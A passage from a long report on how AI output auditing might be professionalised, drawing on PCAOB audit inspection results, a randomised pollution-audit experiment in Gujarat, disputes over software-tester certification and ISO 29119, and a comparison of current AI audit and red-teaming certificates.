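Inspectors pick most audits for apparent risk and only some at random, so these rates probably overstate how common deficiencies are among all audits. The rates also change a lot over time. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* puts the Big Four's rate at 12% in 2020, and it more than doubled over the next two years.

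PCAOB staff attributed the improvement in 2024 partly to more in-person work, more training for junior staff and closer supervision. If they are right, firms improved partly by teaching skills on the job, which is how articled clerks were supposed to learn in 1880. Ernst & Young credits its 2025 result to a $1 billion investment in technology and talent.

George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, is sceptical of the latest fall. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that random variation would produce such a drop across the Big Four about once in 14,000 times, and that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. The SEC had also cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. Audit firms can privately challenge draft findings before publication, and Kramer suspects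 that some did so successfully, though he admits this is speculation. Enforcement weakened over the same period. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that there were 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and that fines halved.

Audit results elsewhere are less encouraging. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that a 2025 survey by the international association of audit regulators showed another small rise in listed-company audits with at least one finding.

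The PCAOB's figures can show that many qualified auditors sign opinions on too little evidence. They can't establish whether auditors have recently improved, because a deficiency rate also depends on the inspectors, and nobody knows how many deficiencies there were to find.

### Does auditing drift towards what is easy to check?

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made a broader criticism in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. During the 1980s and 1990s, auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that nobody could say how much assurance these audits provided, because there was seldom an independent way to check an auditor's conclusion. Auditors therefore pointed to the procedures they had followed.

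Because the quality of teaching or nursing is hard to observe directly, auditors tended to examine an organisation's own controls, for example by checking whether it had a policy, kept records and reviewed its targets. Organisations then learned to produce the records that auditors wanted, which made them easier to audit but not necessarily better. When something went badly wrong, the usual response was to demand more auditing. An auditor of a medical chatbot could similarly confirm that the developer has a testing policy and signed test reports without checking any of the chatbot's answers, such as those about paracetamol.

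Other accounting researchers objected that Power had stretched the word "audit" to cover inspections, performance targets and league tables, which work in different ways, and had offered little systematic evidence about what auditors do. Checking controls can also be sensible, because nobody can examine every payment a bank makes and an auditor may learn more by testing the system meant to block bad ones. The drift can also be reversed, as it was when the 1939 rules required auditors to check the warehouse instead of relying on paperwork.

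Changes at the PCAOB may soon test Power's argument. *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that a new standard for audit firms' internal quality control takes effect on 15 December 2026. In August the PCAOB published discussion papers on using firms' quality-control systems to inform its inspections. Inspectors might use what they learn about those systems to find the weakest audits, or they might end up reading about a firm's controls instead of its audits, as Power would predict.

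### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested whether auditors were right, which Power complained that nobody measures. The auditors measured pollution from factories, and the researchers sent other people to measure it again.

Since 1996 the most polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to submit an audit every year. Each four-person audit team had to include people with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the state's pollution regulator recertified the team every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants that reported a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant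 cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently were not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
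- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

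Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but in the backchecks, 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% of backcheck readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

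The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors working under them still placed 39% of the smoke readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have cut pollution most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. A few extremely high readings at plants under the old rules account for part of the result, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

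### Incentives and credentials

Every auditor in the experiment held the same certification, whichever rules applied. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, a difference that cannot be explained by better auditors joining the scheme.

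Certification was not enough to make auditors honest when plants chose and paid them, but it was still useful. The colleges that ran the backchecks were also certified auditors, and the new rules worked only because the people on both sides knew how to take a sample. Certification also gave auditors something to lose if the regulator caught them lying. The problem in Gujarat was dishonesty, so the experiment cannot show whether better pay would help auditors who try to find an error and miss it.

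It also cannot show which of the new rules mattered most, since plants got them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. They expected the rules to depend on one another. A higher fee alone, for example, would not stop a plant from paying for a favorable report on the side.

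### What carries over to AI

AI auditing has almost the same payment problem. AI developers usually decide which outside evaluators get access to unreleased models, and often pay them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between developers and audit firms. It also calls for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. One obvious option is for developers to pay into a fund like Gujarat's and for somebody else to assign the auditor. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, where any certified team could sample a textile plant's waste water. A random draw of AI auditors could easily send a cybersecurity specialist to audit a chatbot that gives advice on medicines.

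Backchecks should work too, with some changes. Suppose an auditor asks the chatbot 200 dosage questions and reports two wrong answers, and a second team repeats the test and finds 12. If the chatbot had not changed, a gap that wide would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the first audit would deserve a closer look. If the second team found four, that would not show a problem with the first audit, because a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next. The second team would also need to test the same version of the chatbot. The typical backcheck in Gujarat took place ten days after the audit, and a developer might replace the model in that time.

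For the same reason, the yearly cycle of financial auditing is poorly suited to AI systems. A company closes its books on a fixed date, and the figures for that year don't change unless someone corrects them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and to treat it as expired when those conditions no longer hold, with automated monitoring between full audits. This monitoring would catch changes quickly, but it could also lead auditors to favour whatever a machine can score, which is the drift that Power described.

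A deeper difference is that auditors of AI outputs often lack agreed rules. Accounting standards set out how a company should value its stock, and an auditor can compare the accounts with them. Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit for each pollutant and an instrument to measure it. Some chatbot errors can be checked in a similar way, such as a dose above the printed maximum. Many others have no such reference, and the clinicians in Farrow and colleagues' study often disagreed about how serious an error was.

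Gujarat's bonus could therefore backfire if AI auditors earned it by agreeing with a second auditor. Someone who correctly reported a subtle danger that the second auditor had missed would lose the bonus, and would soon learn to report only what others report. It would be safer to plant known errors among the chatbot's answers and pay auditors for finding them, with no penalty for raising other concerns they can support with evidence.

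## Why did software testers split over certification and standards?

Software testing is much closer to AI output auditing than accounting is, and testers have argued about how to professionalize their work since the late 1990s. Supporters believe certificates and standards gave a neglected occupation a common language and some respect. Opponents believe they reward people for memorizing definitions and filling in forms. Much of the quarrel arose because employers came to treat an exam in basic knowledge as evidence of skill.

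### A one-hour exam

In the early 1990s few people specialized in software testing, and most of the industry assumed anybody could do it. Dorothy Graham (2011), in *Part 2. A bit of history about ISTQB certification*, recalls that colleagues thought it odd to enjoy testing. Graham, a British trainer, joined a group that the consultant Paul Gerrard formed at a 1997 conference to design a qualification. The Information Systems Examination Board (ISEB), part of the British Computer Society, lent the group rooms and paid its travel costs. The first candidates received Foundation certificates in October 1998.

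Graham and Mark Fewster announced the exam that month in BCS's *Are Testers crazy*. Candidates paid £100 and had an hour to answer 40 multiple-choice questions. They could take an optional three-day course first. Most of the scheme's seven aims concerned recognition, careers and good practice. But one was to let software suppliers advertise that they hired certified testers, so the certificate was partly a marketing tool from the start.

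The Foundation exam still has 40 questions, and the pass mark is 26. If each question has four options, someone who knows 22 answers and guesses the other 18 has about a 70% chance of passing. That may be acceptable for a test of basic knowledge, but it makes the exam a poor way to choose a tester.

More than two thousand people had earned the ISEB software testing certificate by the end of 2000, according to Gerrard in BCS's *The ISEB scheme so far* (2000). As an employer, Gerrard expected a certified applicant at least to understand what he was talking about. EvilTester's *a short history of my iseb software testing certification involvement* (2008) describes a trade-press advertisement that promised far more, offering a well-paid testing career after one week's training and the certificate.

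The scheme spread abroad through the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB). Accounts of its founding differ. Graham remembers the founding meeting being in Sweden in 2001, while *ISTQB Certifications Under the Lens* (Garousi, Keleş and Değirmenci, 2026) places it in Edinburgh in 2002. Goericke, in *The future of software quality assurance*, also gives 2002 and lists eight founding countries. ISTQB's *A global milestone in software quality* (2025) gives 1998, the year of the first British exam. In 2004, ISEB and ISTQB agreed to develop a single worldwide syllabus (*International syllabus being developed for software-testing specialists*, 2004), and the first ISTQB Foundation syllabus appeared the next year.

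By May 2026 ISTQB had held over 1.5 million exams and issued more than 1.2 million certificates in over 130 countries, according to Garousi and colleagues. The number of certified people must be smaller, because anyone with a higher certificate also has the Foundation one. Garousi and colleagues also cite rough estimates of five to nine million testers worldwide. On those figures, at most about a quarter of testers hold an ISTQB certificate, and probably a good deal fewer.

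### Why the exam did not test skill

Graham agrees with the critics that passing the Foundation exam does not show that someone can test well, but describes the exam's intended purpose as "removing the bottom layer of ignorance".

The group considered four ways to assess skill but saw difficulties with each, according to Graham (2011) in *Part 3. Certification schemes do not assess tester skill*. Different interviewers would question people differently. A project brought from the workplace might be somebody else's. Observing candidates at work would take a lot of time, and assessors would struggle to compare different jobs fairly. A long supervised practical task would have to suit people from very different industries. The group therefore began with vocabulary and simple techniques, and hoped to build on them later.

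Victorian accountants dealt with the same difficulties by making trainees spend five years in a practitioner's office, whereas ISEB required no experience. The supervised task might be easier to arrange for AI auditors than it was for testers in 1998. An examiner could give every candidate a hundred chatbot answers, some with planted errors, and prepare separate sets on medicines, law or banking.

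Graham thinks it is unfair to blame an exam for failing to do something its authors never intended. That is a good defence of the people who wrote the syllabus, but a weaker one of those who now sell the certificate, since ISTQB's 2025 announcement lists "Proof of Competence" among the benefits. Stephen Hill, a tester who had passed two of the higher ISEB exams and valued the courses, replied to Graham that senior managers assumed too much about what certificate holders had shown they could do. Graham accepted that passing the exam "only means you have passed an exam".

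### The case against certification

James Bach, an American testing consultant, belongs to the context-driven school of testers. Its members hold that no practice is best everywhere, so testers have to choose methods that suit the project. *Against Certification* (Bach, 2025) gives the fullest case against tester certificates. The essay is much older than its 2025 date, since readers were commenting on it in June 2006.

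Bach argues that a certificate marks membership of a community, so whoever awards it has to speak for that community. Testers have no such body. They belong to rival schools with different vocabularies and values, and most of them, in Bach's experience, never read a book on testing or go to a conference. A committee's agreement on a syllabus therefore shows only that its own members agree. Graham answers that beginners need simple common ground, and that an idea unsuited to one company may be what another needs. This is a reasonable way to choose what to teach, but it does not settle who should decide which answers are correct.

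Bach's next premise is that a certification exam is itself a poor test. For example, a candidate might correctly define boundary testing as trying values at the edge of a permitted range, but still not think to ask a medical chatbot about both 1,000 mg and 1,001 mg of paracetamol. Bach reports that certified testers did no better than others on practical exercises in his classes, but he gives no figures, and people who choose his classes may not be typical.

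A small expert panel has since largely supported Graham's description of the exam. Garousi and colleagues asked four experts, two with several ISTQB certificates and two with none, to rate common criticisms of certification from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair). The complaint that exams overemphasize memorization averaged 4.5, and the complaint that they do not properly measure skill averaged 4.25. When rating the accuracy of common praise, the experts gave 4.75 to the claim that certification provides basic knowledge and shared terms, but only 3.0 to the claim that it makes testing more structured and efficient. Four people's opinions cannot show how certified testers perform.

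The third premise is that a syllabus holds back new ideas. Bach argues that once one exists, people look up the answer instead of rethinking it, committees avoid disputes, and trainers resist changes that would force them to rewrite their courses. Gerrard, one of the scheme's founders, supplied some evidence for this when he told Graham that he had published corrections to the Advanced syllabus in 2008 and that the uncorrected version was still on offer three years later. Graham had already acknowledged, in answer to other readers, that an established scheme changes slowly because many people have to agree. ISTQB has since widened its range to include certificates in AI testing. It announced five new or updated certificates in November 2026 and will retire three in January. It can therefore add and remove subjects, but Gerrard's complaint was about errors in a syllabus already in use.

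Bach also objects to what the syllabuses teach, much of which he calls folklore. One of his examples is the rule that every test must have an expected result fixed in advance. The rule suits a payroll program, where a tester can calculate the right wage before running the software, but it suits a chatbot much less well. The designer in van der Maden and colleagues' interviews who asked whether each fictional character sounded like a real person could not have written down the right reply beforehand.

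Bach's remaining objections concern money and accountability. Consultants had told him that certification was a gold mine, and he objects that certified testers who do bad work don't lose their certificates. Bach has a financial interest too, since he sells training. Graham used to sell courses leading to the exam. She had stopped by the time she wrote *Part 1. Certification is evil* (Graham, 2011), though she was updating a textbook for the syllabus.

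Even if all these premises are true, they are a stronger argument against the existing certificates than against certification itself. Bach says he could support a scheme that identified the community it represented, tested skill, had been tried in the field and was open to criticism. Until such a scheme exists, he wants employers to rely on job interviews and on watching people work. That is good advice for employers who can recognise good testing, but many cannot.

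### A credential built on evidence

Cem Kaner, a professor of software engineering, used to tell testers that certificates had no value, but hundreds of thousands of them got certified anyway. In *Why propose an advanced certification in software testing*, he explains that he had missed why even a weak credential seemed better than none. Testers were tired of their colleagues treating them as unskilled, recruiters could not tell good testers from those who only seemed good, and managers had to justify salaries to people who did not understand the work.

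Kaner had already tried to build a better exam. In 2006 he and Mike Kelly began holding workshops on an "Open Certification", which would draw questions at random from a large public pool. The plan ran into the disagreements Bach had described. If testers use six definitions of "test case", an examiner must either pick one or make candidates memorize all six and who wrote each one. The software and questions would also have been expensive to maintain, and training companies would soon have sold preparation courses for the free exam. Worst of all, the exam would still have been multiple-choice, so they dropped the project.

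His next idea, from 2014, was a public file of evidence about each tester. Kaner, in *A proposal for an advanced certification in software testing*, describes what it would contain:

- a relevant degree, or a case for waiving that requirement
- practical training, perhaps 100 classroom hours, some of it advanced
- a pass in a supervised advanced exam, which could come from any of several competing schools
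- a detailed work history that future employers could compare with the applicant's other claims
- at least three signed letters from respected people in the field
- continuing study and a promise to follow a code of ethics

The certifying board would publish everything. Kaner expected people to think carefully before signing a permanent public endorsement, and applicants to exaggerate less if former colleagues could read what they wrote.

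The proposal also explains why the two camps wanted different exams. An exam is reliable if different markers give the same answer the same mark, and valid if it measures the ability people care about. Kaner thought ISTQB aimed for reliability, so it favoured questions with one clearly correct answer from a short published syllabus. In his own BBST courses, students wrote reasoned essays and were welcome to argue different points of view. He believed this measured complex skill better, but admitted that markers would agree less often, even if two people read every paper. An exam for AI auditors would involve the same choice, because markers can easily agree on whether a candidate spotted a wrong dose but will agree less on whether the candidate judged its seriousness well.

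Kaner acknowledged that applicants could cheat on the portfolio, that a certificate would not guarantee competence, and that the board would at first be unable to punish anyone who broke the code. Somebody would also have to decide which courses and exams counted. The scheme seems never to have got beyond a proposal. A similar American credential had already failed to last. Jim Hazen, who earned it in 1997, told Kaner that applicants had originally submitted their experience for review, and that the organisation behind it later switched to an exam, in his view to make money.

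### The dispute over ISO 29119

The argument over certificates became a public fight in August 2014, when the International Society for Software Testing petitioned against ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a new international standard for software testing. Banks, in *About ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119*, lists its five parts: concepts, test processes, documentation, test techniques and keyword-driven testing, in which testers build automated tests from reusable named actions. They replaced several older British and American standards. Three parts had already been published, according to Bloor's *A storm about testing* (2014), and the documents cost around £120 to download.

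The second and third parts caused most of the disagreement. An organisation following them would write a testing policy and strategy, plan and monitor each project's testing, design and run the tests, record the results and report incidents. A pharmacy testing its chatbot would produce a plan, a list of test cases, a log, a set of incident reports and a final report. It could claim full conformance by meeting every requirement, or tailored conformance by meeting some and justifying what it left out.

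The testing consultant James Christie, whose conference talk that summer helped start the protest, argued that this paperwork was largely wasted and distracted testers from useful preparation. Quality Intelligence's *Signing the ISO 29119 Petition and the Tester's Manifesto* (2014) makes the related point that the standard covers documents about testing and captures little of what a skilled tester does. Andrew Banks, who belonged to the British panel that shadowed the standard's working group, replied in *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 Faces Objections* that any formal testing needs a specification, test cases and recorded results. Both sides could be right, because a regulator cannot check a test that nobody recorded, but even complete records do not show that anyone tried the question that would have exposed the fault.

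The petitioners also denied that testers had agreed to the standard. ISO defines consensus partly as the absence of sustained opposition from any important interest group, though it does not require unanimity. Bach (2014), in *How Not to Standardize Testing (ISO 29119)*, said that the working group had reached agreement by leaving out the context-driven school, which he expected to reject any standard based on templates. Professional Tester's *Book burners threaten (old) new testing standard* (2014) answered that nobody would ever publish anything if everyone had to agree first. The magazine accused the protesters of wanting to present testing as a "mystic art" with themselves as its gurus, but conceded that the standard was too expensive and its drafts too hard to obtain. Banks said that opponents should have worked through their national standards bodies. That route was open in principle,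 but favoured people whose employers would pay for their time.

### Could a voluntary standard become compulsory?

Kaner objected to ISO 29119 on legal grounds. In Context-Driven Testing's *Please sign the Petition to Stop ISO 29119*, he imagined a consultant whose bad advice leads a client to release faulty software. The client's customers lose money, and everyone sues the consultant for malpractice. A court would have to decide whether the consultant was a professional and whether the advice met the profession's ordinary level of competence. Kaner argued that a comprehensive ISO standard would influence both decisions, because it would make testing look more like a profession and give the judge a ready description of competent work. A consultant who had deliberately tested in another way would then have to persuade the court that the standard was wrong.

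The argument is plausible but limited, because American courts generally treat an industry standard as evidence of reasonable care, which a defendant can answer with other evidence. Kaner did not name a tester who had lost such a case, and a tester could hardly have lost one under a standard whose first parts were less than a year old. He also noted that a certificate with disciplinary rules would make its holders look more like professionals, and so easier to sue. Bach had complained that certified testers faced no consequences for bad work, but imposing consequences would expose them to the liability that worried Kaner.

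Stuart Reid, a British consultant, was convenor of the working group. His 2013 presentation, *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 The New International Software Testing Standards*, described standards as guidelines that are not compulsory unless a person or organisation makes them so. InfoQ's *Reaction to Proposed Software Testing Standard* quotes Christie's warning that buyers and their lawyers would make the standard compulsory by writing compliance into contracts, so that companies would have to follow it to win business. Reid and Christie agreed about how a voluntary standard becomes compulsory but differed over how much this mattered. Banks pointed out that the older standards had existed for many years without becoming mandatory.

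Reid replied to the petition on 8 September 2014. He denied that big business had driven the work, saying the seven editors came from a government department, a charity, a university and three small or mid-sized consultancies, and that one was semi-retired. He also said the standard had no link with ISTQB's certificates.

Michael Bolton, another context-driven consultant, checked these statements on his website, DevelopSense. He was concerned about conflicts of interest, whatever the size of the firms. By his count, six of the group's nine core members had ties to consultancies, and Reid's firm sold help with adopting the standard. Reid was also a past president of ISTQB. A reader then supplied a comment by Anne Mette Hass, one of the editors, saying that the standard was "based on the ISTQB syllabi". Shared members alone would not prove a link, but Hass's comment is hard to reconcile with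 Reid's denial.

Disclosure of financial interests matters when a small group writes both the exam and the standard. Such interests don't show that the testing standard was bad, since the people who know most about testing usually sell their knowledge. AI assurance firms that help draft standards for AI audits will be in a similar position.

### What happened to the standard

The petition did not stop the project. The parts on test techniques and keyword-driven testing came out in 2015 and 2016, and new editions of the parts on processes, documentation and techniques followed in 2021. LVS's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 7/WG 26*, a list from Latvia's standards body, shows the 2022 edition of the first part as in force.

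Some of the changes went in the direction the critics wanted. ISO/IEC (2021) issued separate guidance on adapting the standard to agile projects, in which teams build software in short cycles with less advance planning. The proposal to revise the techniques part, posted by Britain's national standards body, BSI, refers to a simplified process for designing and running tests. But the standard still relies on defined processes and documents, which the context-driven testers had rejected.

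It is hard to tell how many companies use the standard. The working group called it "widely used in industry" in its proposal to revise the processes part, also posted by BSI, but the group was seeking approval for a new edition, and "widely" is vague. National standards bodies voted to keep the standard when it came up for review, which suggests that it had some users. The petitioners' fears and the drafters' hopes can't be checked properly without figures on how many contracts require the standard and what happens to testing when they do.

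### Do written scripts find more faults?

Researchers have directly tested one part of the dispute, the choice between scripted and exploratory testing. Scripted testers write test cases in advance and then carry them out, while exploratory testers design each test as they go, using what they learned from the last one. Context-driven testers have long championed exploratory testing, and much red teaming works the same way.

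In *Defect Detection Efficiency*, Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2007) asked 79 software engineering students to test a text editor containing both natural and planted faults. Each student spent 90 minutes following test cases they had written beforehand and another 90 minutes exploring without any. They found an average of about 7.0 faults when exploring and 6.4 when following test cases, a difference that could be due to chance. The faults were similar in difficulty and severity. Students made more false reports when following test cases, which had also taken them hours to write before the session.

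Itkonen and Mäntylä repeated the experiment with 51 students in *Are Test Cases Needed?* (2014) and got much the same results. In *An Experiment on the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Exploratory Testing* (2015), Afzal and colleagues studied 24 working testers and 46 students and found a clear advantage for exploration. Their scripted testers had to write the test cases within the same 90 minutes, which helps explain the larger gap.

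These results undermine the idea that testers need detailed scripts to find faults, at least in a short session on a familiar kind of program, but they do not show that a standard is useless. Itkonen and Mäntylä acknowledged that test cases help large organisations manage their testing, and some of the students who tested without scripts had trouble keeping track of what they had done. An auditor whose conclusion others will rely on needs a record of what was tested. A sensible compromise would be to let AI auditors explore without scripts while software logs every prompt and reply.

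### A licence that few engineers wanted

While testers argued about voluntary certificates, American engineers were debating whether software engineers should need a licence. Texas began to license them in 1998. The next year the council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the leading society of computer scientists, said that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. In 2000 the ACM also withdrew from a joint effort with the IEEE Computer Society to define the profession's body of knowledge. The ACM's advisers doubted that the field had enough settled knowledge to base an exam on, and pointed out that the general engineering exam covered subjects programmers rarely use, such as thermodynamics. The IEEE, a larger society of engineers, was more favourable to licensing, and Kaner found that the two were still on opposite sides in 2014.

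Supporters of licensing got an exam in April 2013, when the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the tests that American states use to license engineers, first offered one in software engineering. Only 81 people took it in the first five sittings. The council announced in 2018 that it would drop the exam, and held the last sitting in April 2019.

Few programmers had any reason to sit the licensing exam, because most states let engineers work for a company without a licence and require one only from those who offer their services to the public. The small turnout therefore does not show that the exam was bad. ISTQB's certificates had no legal force, but many employers asked for them, and anyone could prepare for the Foundation exam in a few days. If AI auditing follows the same pattern, the credential that spreads will be the one that buyers ask for and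 candidates can easily get, whether or not it measures skill.

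## Which credentials can an AI evaluator earn, and do credentials predict good work?

An AI evaluator in late 2026 can choose from about ten certificates or work without one. Most use multiple-choice questions to test knowledge of AI governance or software testing, while two new red-teaming certificates require candidates to attack a simulated company. No issuer seems to have published a comparison of its certificate holders with equally experienced people without one. The best evidence on whether credentials predict good work therefore comes from other occupations, including accounting, midwifery and teaching.

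### Certificates for auditors and governance staff

ISACA, an association for people who audit and manage information technology, offers a certificate in AI audit called AAIA. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* gives AI operations 46% of the exam, governance and risk 33%, and audit tools and techniques 21%. Only two of the 17 topics deal directly with what an AI system produces: supervising its outputs and decisions, and techniques for testing it. More than a third of the outline's 23 tasks involve evaluating an organisation's policies or management programmes, such as those for privacy or access. Someone who prepared for this exam would know to ask a pharmacy who is responsible for its chatbot's mistakes and what happens after a customer reports one, but the exam would not show whether that person could find a wrong dose in the chatbot's answers.

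ISACA's AI risk certificate, AAIR, is even further from output auditing. According to *What is covered on the AAIR exam?*, running a risk programme makes up 42% of the exam and governance 37%. Testing models is part of one of the 16 topics.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers the AIGP certificate for people who oversee how an organisation develops and uses AI. According to IAPP's *Certification FAQs*, candidates should plan on at least 30 hours of study. The IAPP promises that every exam question will come from a published outline. This is fair to candidates, but it means the exam cannot reward anyone for noticing a kind of failure the outline omits.

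BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms, offers a certificate closer to actual audit work. Its *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) lists five courses, including one on bias, accuracy and the statistics of AI testing. Candidates then complete a project and sit an exam, for which the handbook provides a sample case study. BABL AI warns in *AI and Algorithm Certificate Program* that the training doesn't cover everything a person needs to audit without supervision from someone more experienced.

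Two other organisations have less settled programmes. ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes audit schemes for particular AI laws and certifies auditors through its own training. In July 2025 Groves and colleagues reported that the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors offered training and codes of conduct. But in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) describes the association as still developing its code and a way to recognise training.

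Shea Brown argues that people with the technical skill to evaluate an AI system often lack training in assurance, such as how to gather evidence and report a conclusion, while trained assurance practitioners often lack the technical skill. Brown runs BABL AI and so has a stake in the subject, but this is a plausible account of the gap in all these schemes. A certificate in one subject doesn't show an employer whether the holder is competent in the other.

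### Certificates for testers and red-teamers

ISTQB replaced its AI-testing syllabus in April 2026. The new *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026) covers language models and red teaming as well as older kinds of machine learning. Stuart Reid, who led the work on ISO 29119, co-wrote it.

The syllabus partly addresses Bach's complaint that testers learn to set an expected result for every test. It includes metamorphic testing, in which the tester checks whether outputs relate to one another as they should, without knowing what each one should be. For example, a chatbot should give the same maximum dose whether a user asks about paracetamol or acetaminophen, the American name for the same drug. A tester can spot a contradiction between the two answers without looking up the correct dose.

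Accredited courses last at least 19.5 hours and include an exercise in exploring a language model for faults. However, Dussa-Zieger and colleagues exclude the practical exercises from the exam. At the lowest of the three exercise levels, trainees only watch a demonstration or a video. ISTQB also lets people study alone, so a candidate could pass without ever testing a language model.

OffSec and Hack The Box, two companies that train people to attack computer systems with the owner's permission, launched AI red-teaming certificates within days of each other in spring 2026. OffSec gives candidates 24 hours to break into a simulated company network and another 24 to submit a report. Going by its points scheme, three-quarters of the marks are for AI-related targets. The network includes two machines with no deliberate weakness, so candidates have to judge when to stop trying. In their reports,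 they must describe every attack in enough detail for a competent reader to repeat it, and they lose points for missing evidence.

Hack The Box gives candidates a week to complete the exam for its Certified Offensive AI Expert (COAE) credential. Hack The Box's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026) lists attacks on training data, language models and the software around them among the subjects. Candidates must also write a technical report of commercial quality, according to the company's *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)*.

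These exams resemble a red-teamer's job much more than a multiple-choice test does, but they focus on security, so a candidate could pass either without having to judge whether a chatbot's advice would harm a patient.

The table compares the main certificates, using the issuers' own descriptions. ISACA's *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals* gives the entry rules for its AI risk certificate, and its *How to get AAIA certified* gives those for its AI audit certificate.

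| Certificate | Entry requirement | Exam | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAIA, ISACA | A general certificate in information systems auditing, or an accounting or internal-audit qualification plus an IT audit or advisory role | 90 multiple-choice questions in 2.5 hours | Auditing how an organisation runs its AI |
| AAIR, ISACA | Experience in IT risk or advisory work, plus one of 25 other certificates | 90 questions | Managing AI risk |
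| AIGP, IAPP | None | 100 multiple-choice questions in 2.75 hours | AI governance |
| AI & Algorithm Auditor, BABL AI | Five courses | Project and exam | Auditing algorithms |
| CT-AI, ISTQB | ISTQB Foundation certificate | 40 multiple-choice questions in one hour | Testing AI systems |
| OSAI, OffSec | None, though OffSec expects solid security skills | 24-hour practical and a report | Attacking AI systems |
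| COAE, Hack The Box | Final assessment of a 12-module course | Seven-day practical and a report | Attacking AI systems |

Renewal rules vary just as much. Holders of the AI audit certificate must complete ten hours of AI training a year. They renew every three years without another exam, according to *Certification*, an entry in the American careers database O*NET OnLine. The IAPP requires continuing education and either a fee of $250 per certification term or membership at $295 a year. OffSec issues two versions of its credential for one exam. OSAI never expires, while OSAI+ lapses after three years unless the holder completes further education.

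ISTQB's *CT-AI Version 2.0* confirms that AI-testing certificates earned under the first version remain valid, so holders do not have to retake the exam. The first version dates from October 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and English-speaking candidates can still take its exam until 21 April 2027. An employer who sees "CT-AI" on an application should therefore ask which version the applicant passed.

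### Checking the bodies that issue certificates

Anyone can sell a certificate, so employers need some way to judge the seller. ISO/IEC 17024, published in 2003 and revised in 2012, is the international standard for bodies that certify people. A body that follows it first analyses the job to establish what people do and what competence they need. It then writes a scheme covering entry requirements, the exam, renewal, and the grounds for suspending or withdrawing a certificate. The body must show that its exams are fair, valid and reliable. It must also hear appeals and manage conflicts of interest, especially if it sells training too. UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States can inspect the body and confirm that it meets the standard.

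The IAPP says that ANAB recognises its certifications under an ISO standard that requires it to keep training and certification separate. Its trainers know which topics the exam covers but cannot see the questions. To set a pass mark, the IAPP first tries the exam on a group of candidates and analyses the results. A board of experts then decides how many correct answers are needed to pass. The IAPP says its certifications in general are accredited, so an employer interested in AIGP should check that ANAB's recognition covers it.

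Accreditation would address some of the software testers' complaints. It would stop trainers from coaching candidates on exam questions the trainers had seen, and it would require the issuer to have a procedure for withdrawing certificates from people who broke its rules. But an accreditor mostly examines how the issuer works. An issuer can usually defend its exam as valid by showing that the questions match the job analysis, without checking how certificate holders perform at work. Power described a similar drift in auditing, where inspectors check an organisation's controls because its results are hard to observe.

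Analyzing the job of AI evaluators would be difficult. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is even roughly right, a job analysis from two years ago could describe a substantially different job.

### What an employer can infer from a pass

Suppose 100 people apply for a certificate and 40 of them are competent. A multiple-choice exam passes 95% of the competent applicants and 60% of the others, so 38 competent people and 36 incompetent ones get the certificate. An employer who hires one of them at random has a 51% chance of getting someone competent:

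38 / (38 + 36) ≈ 0.51

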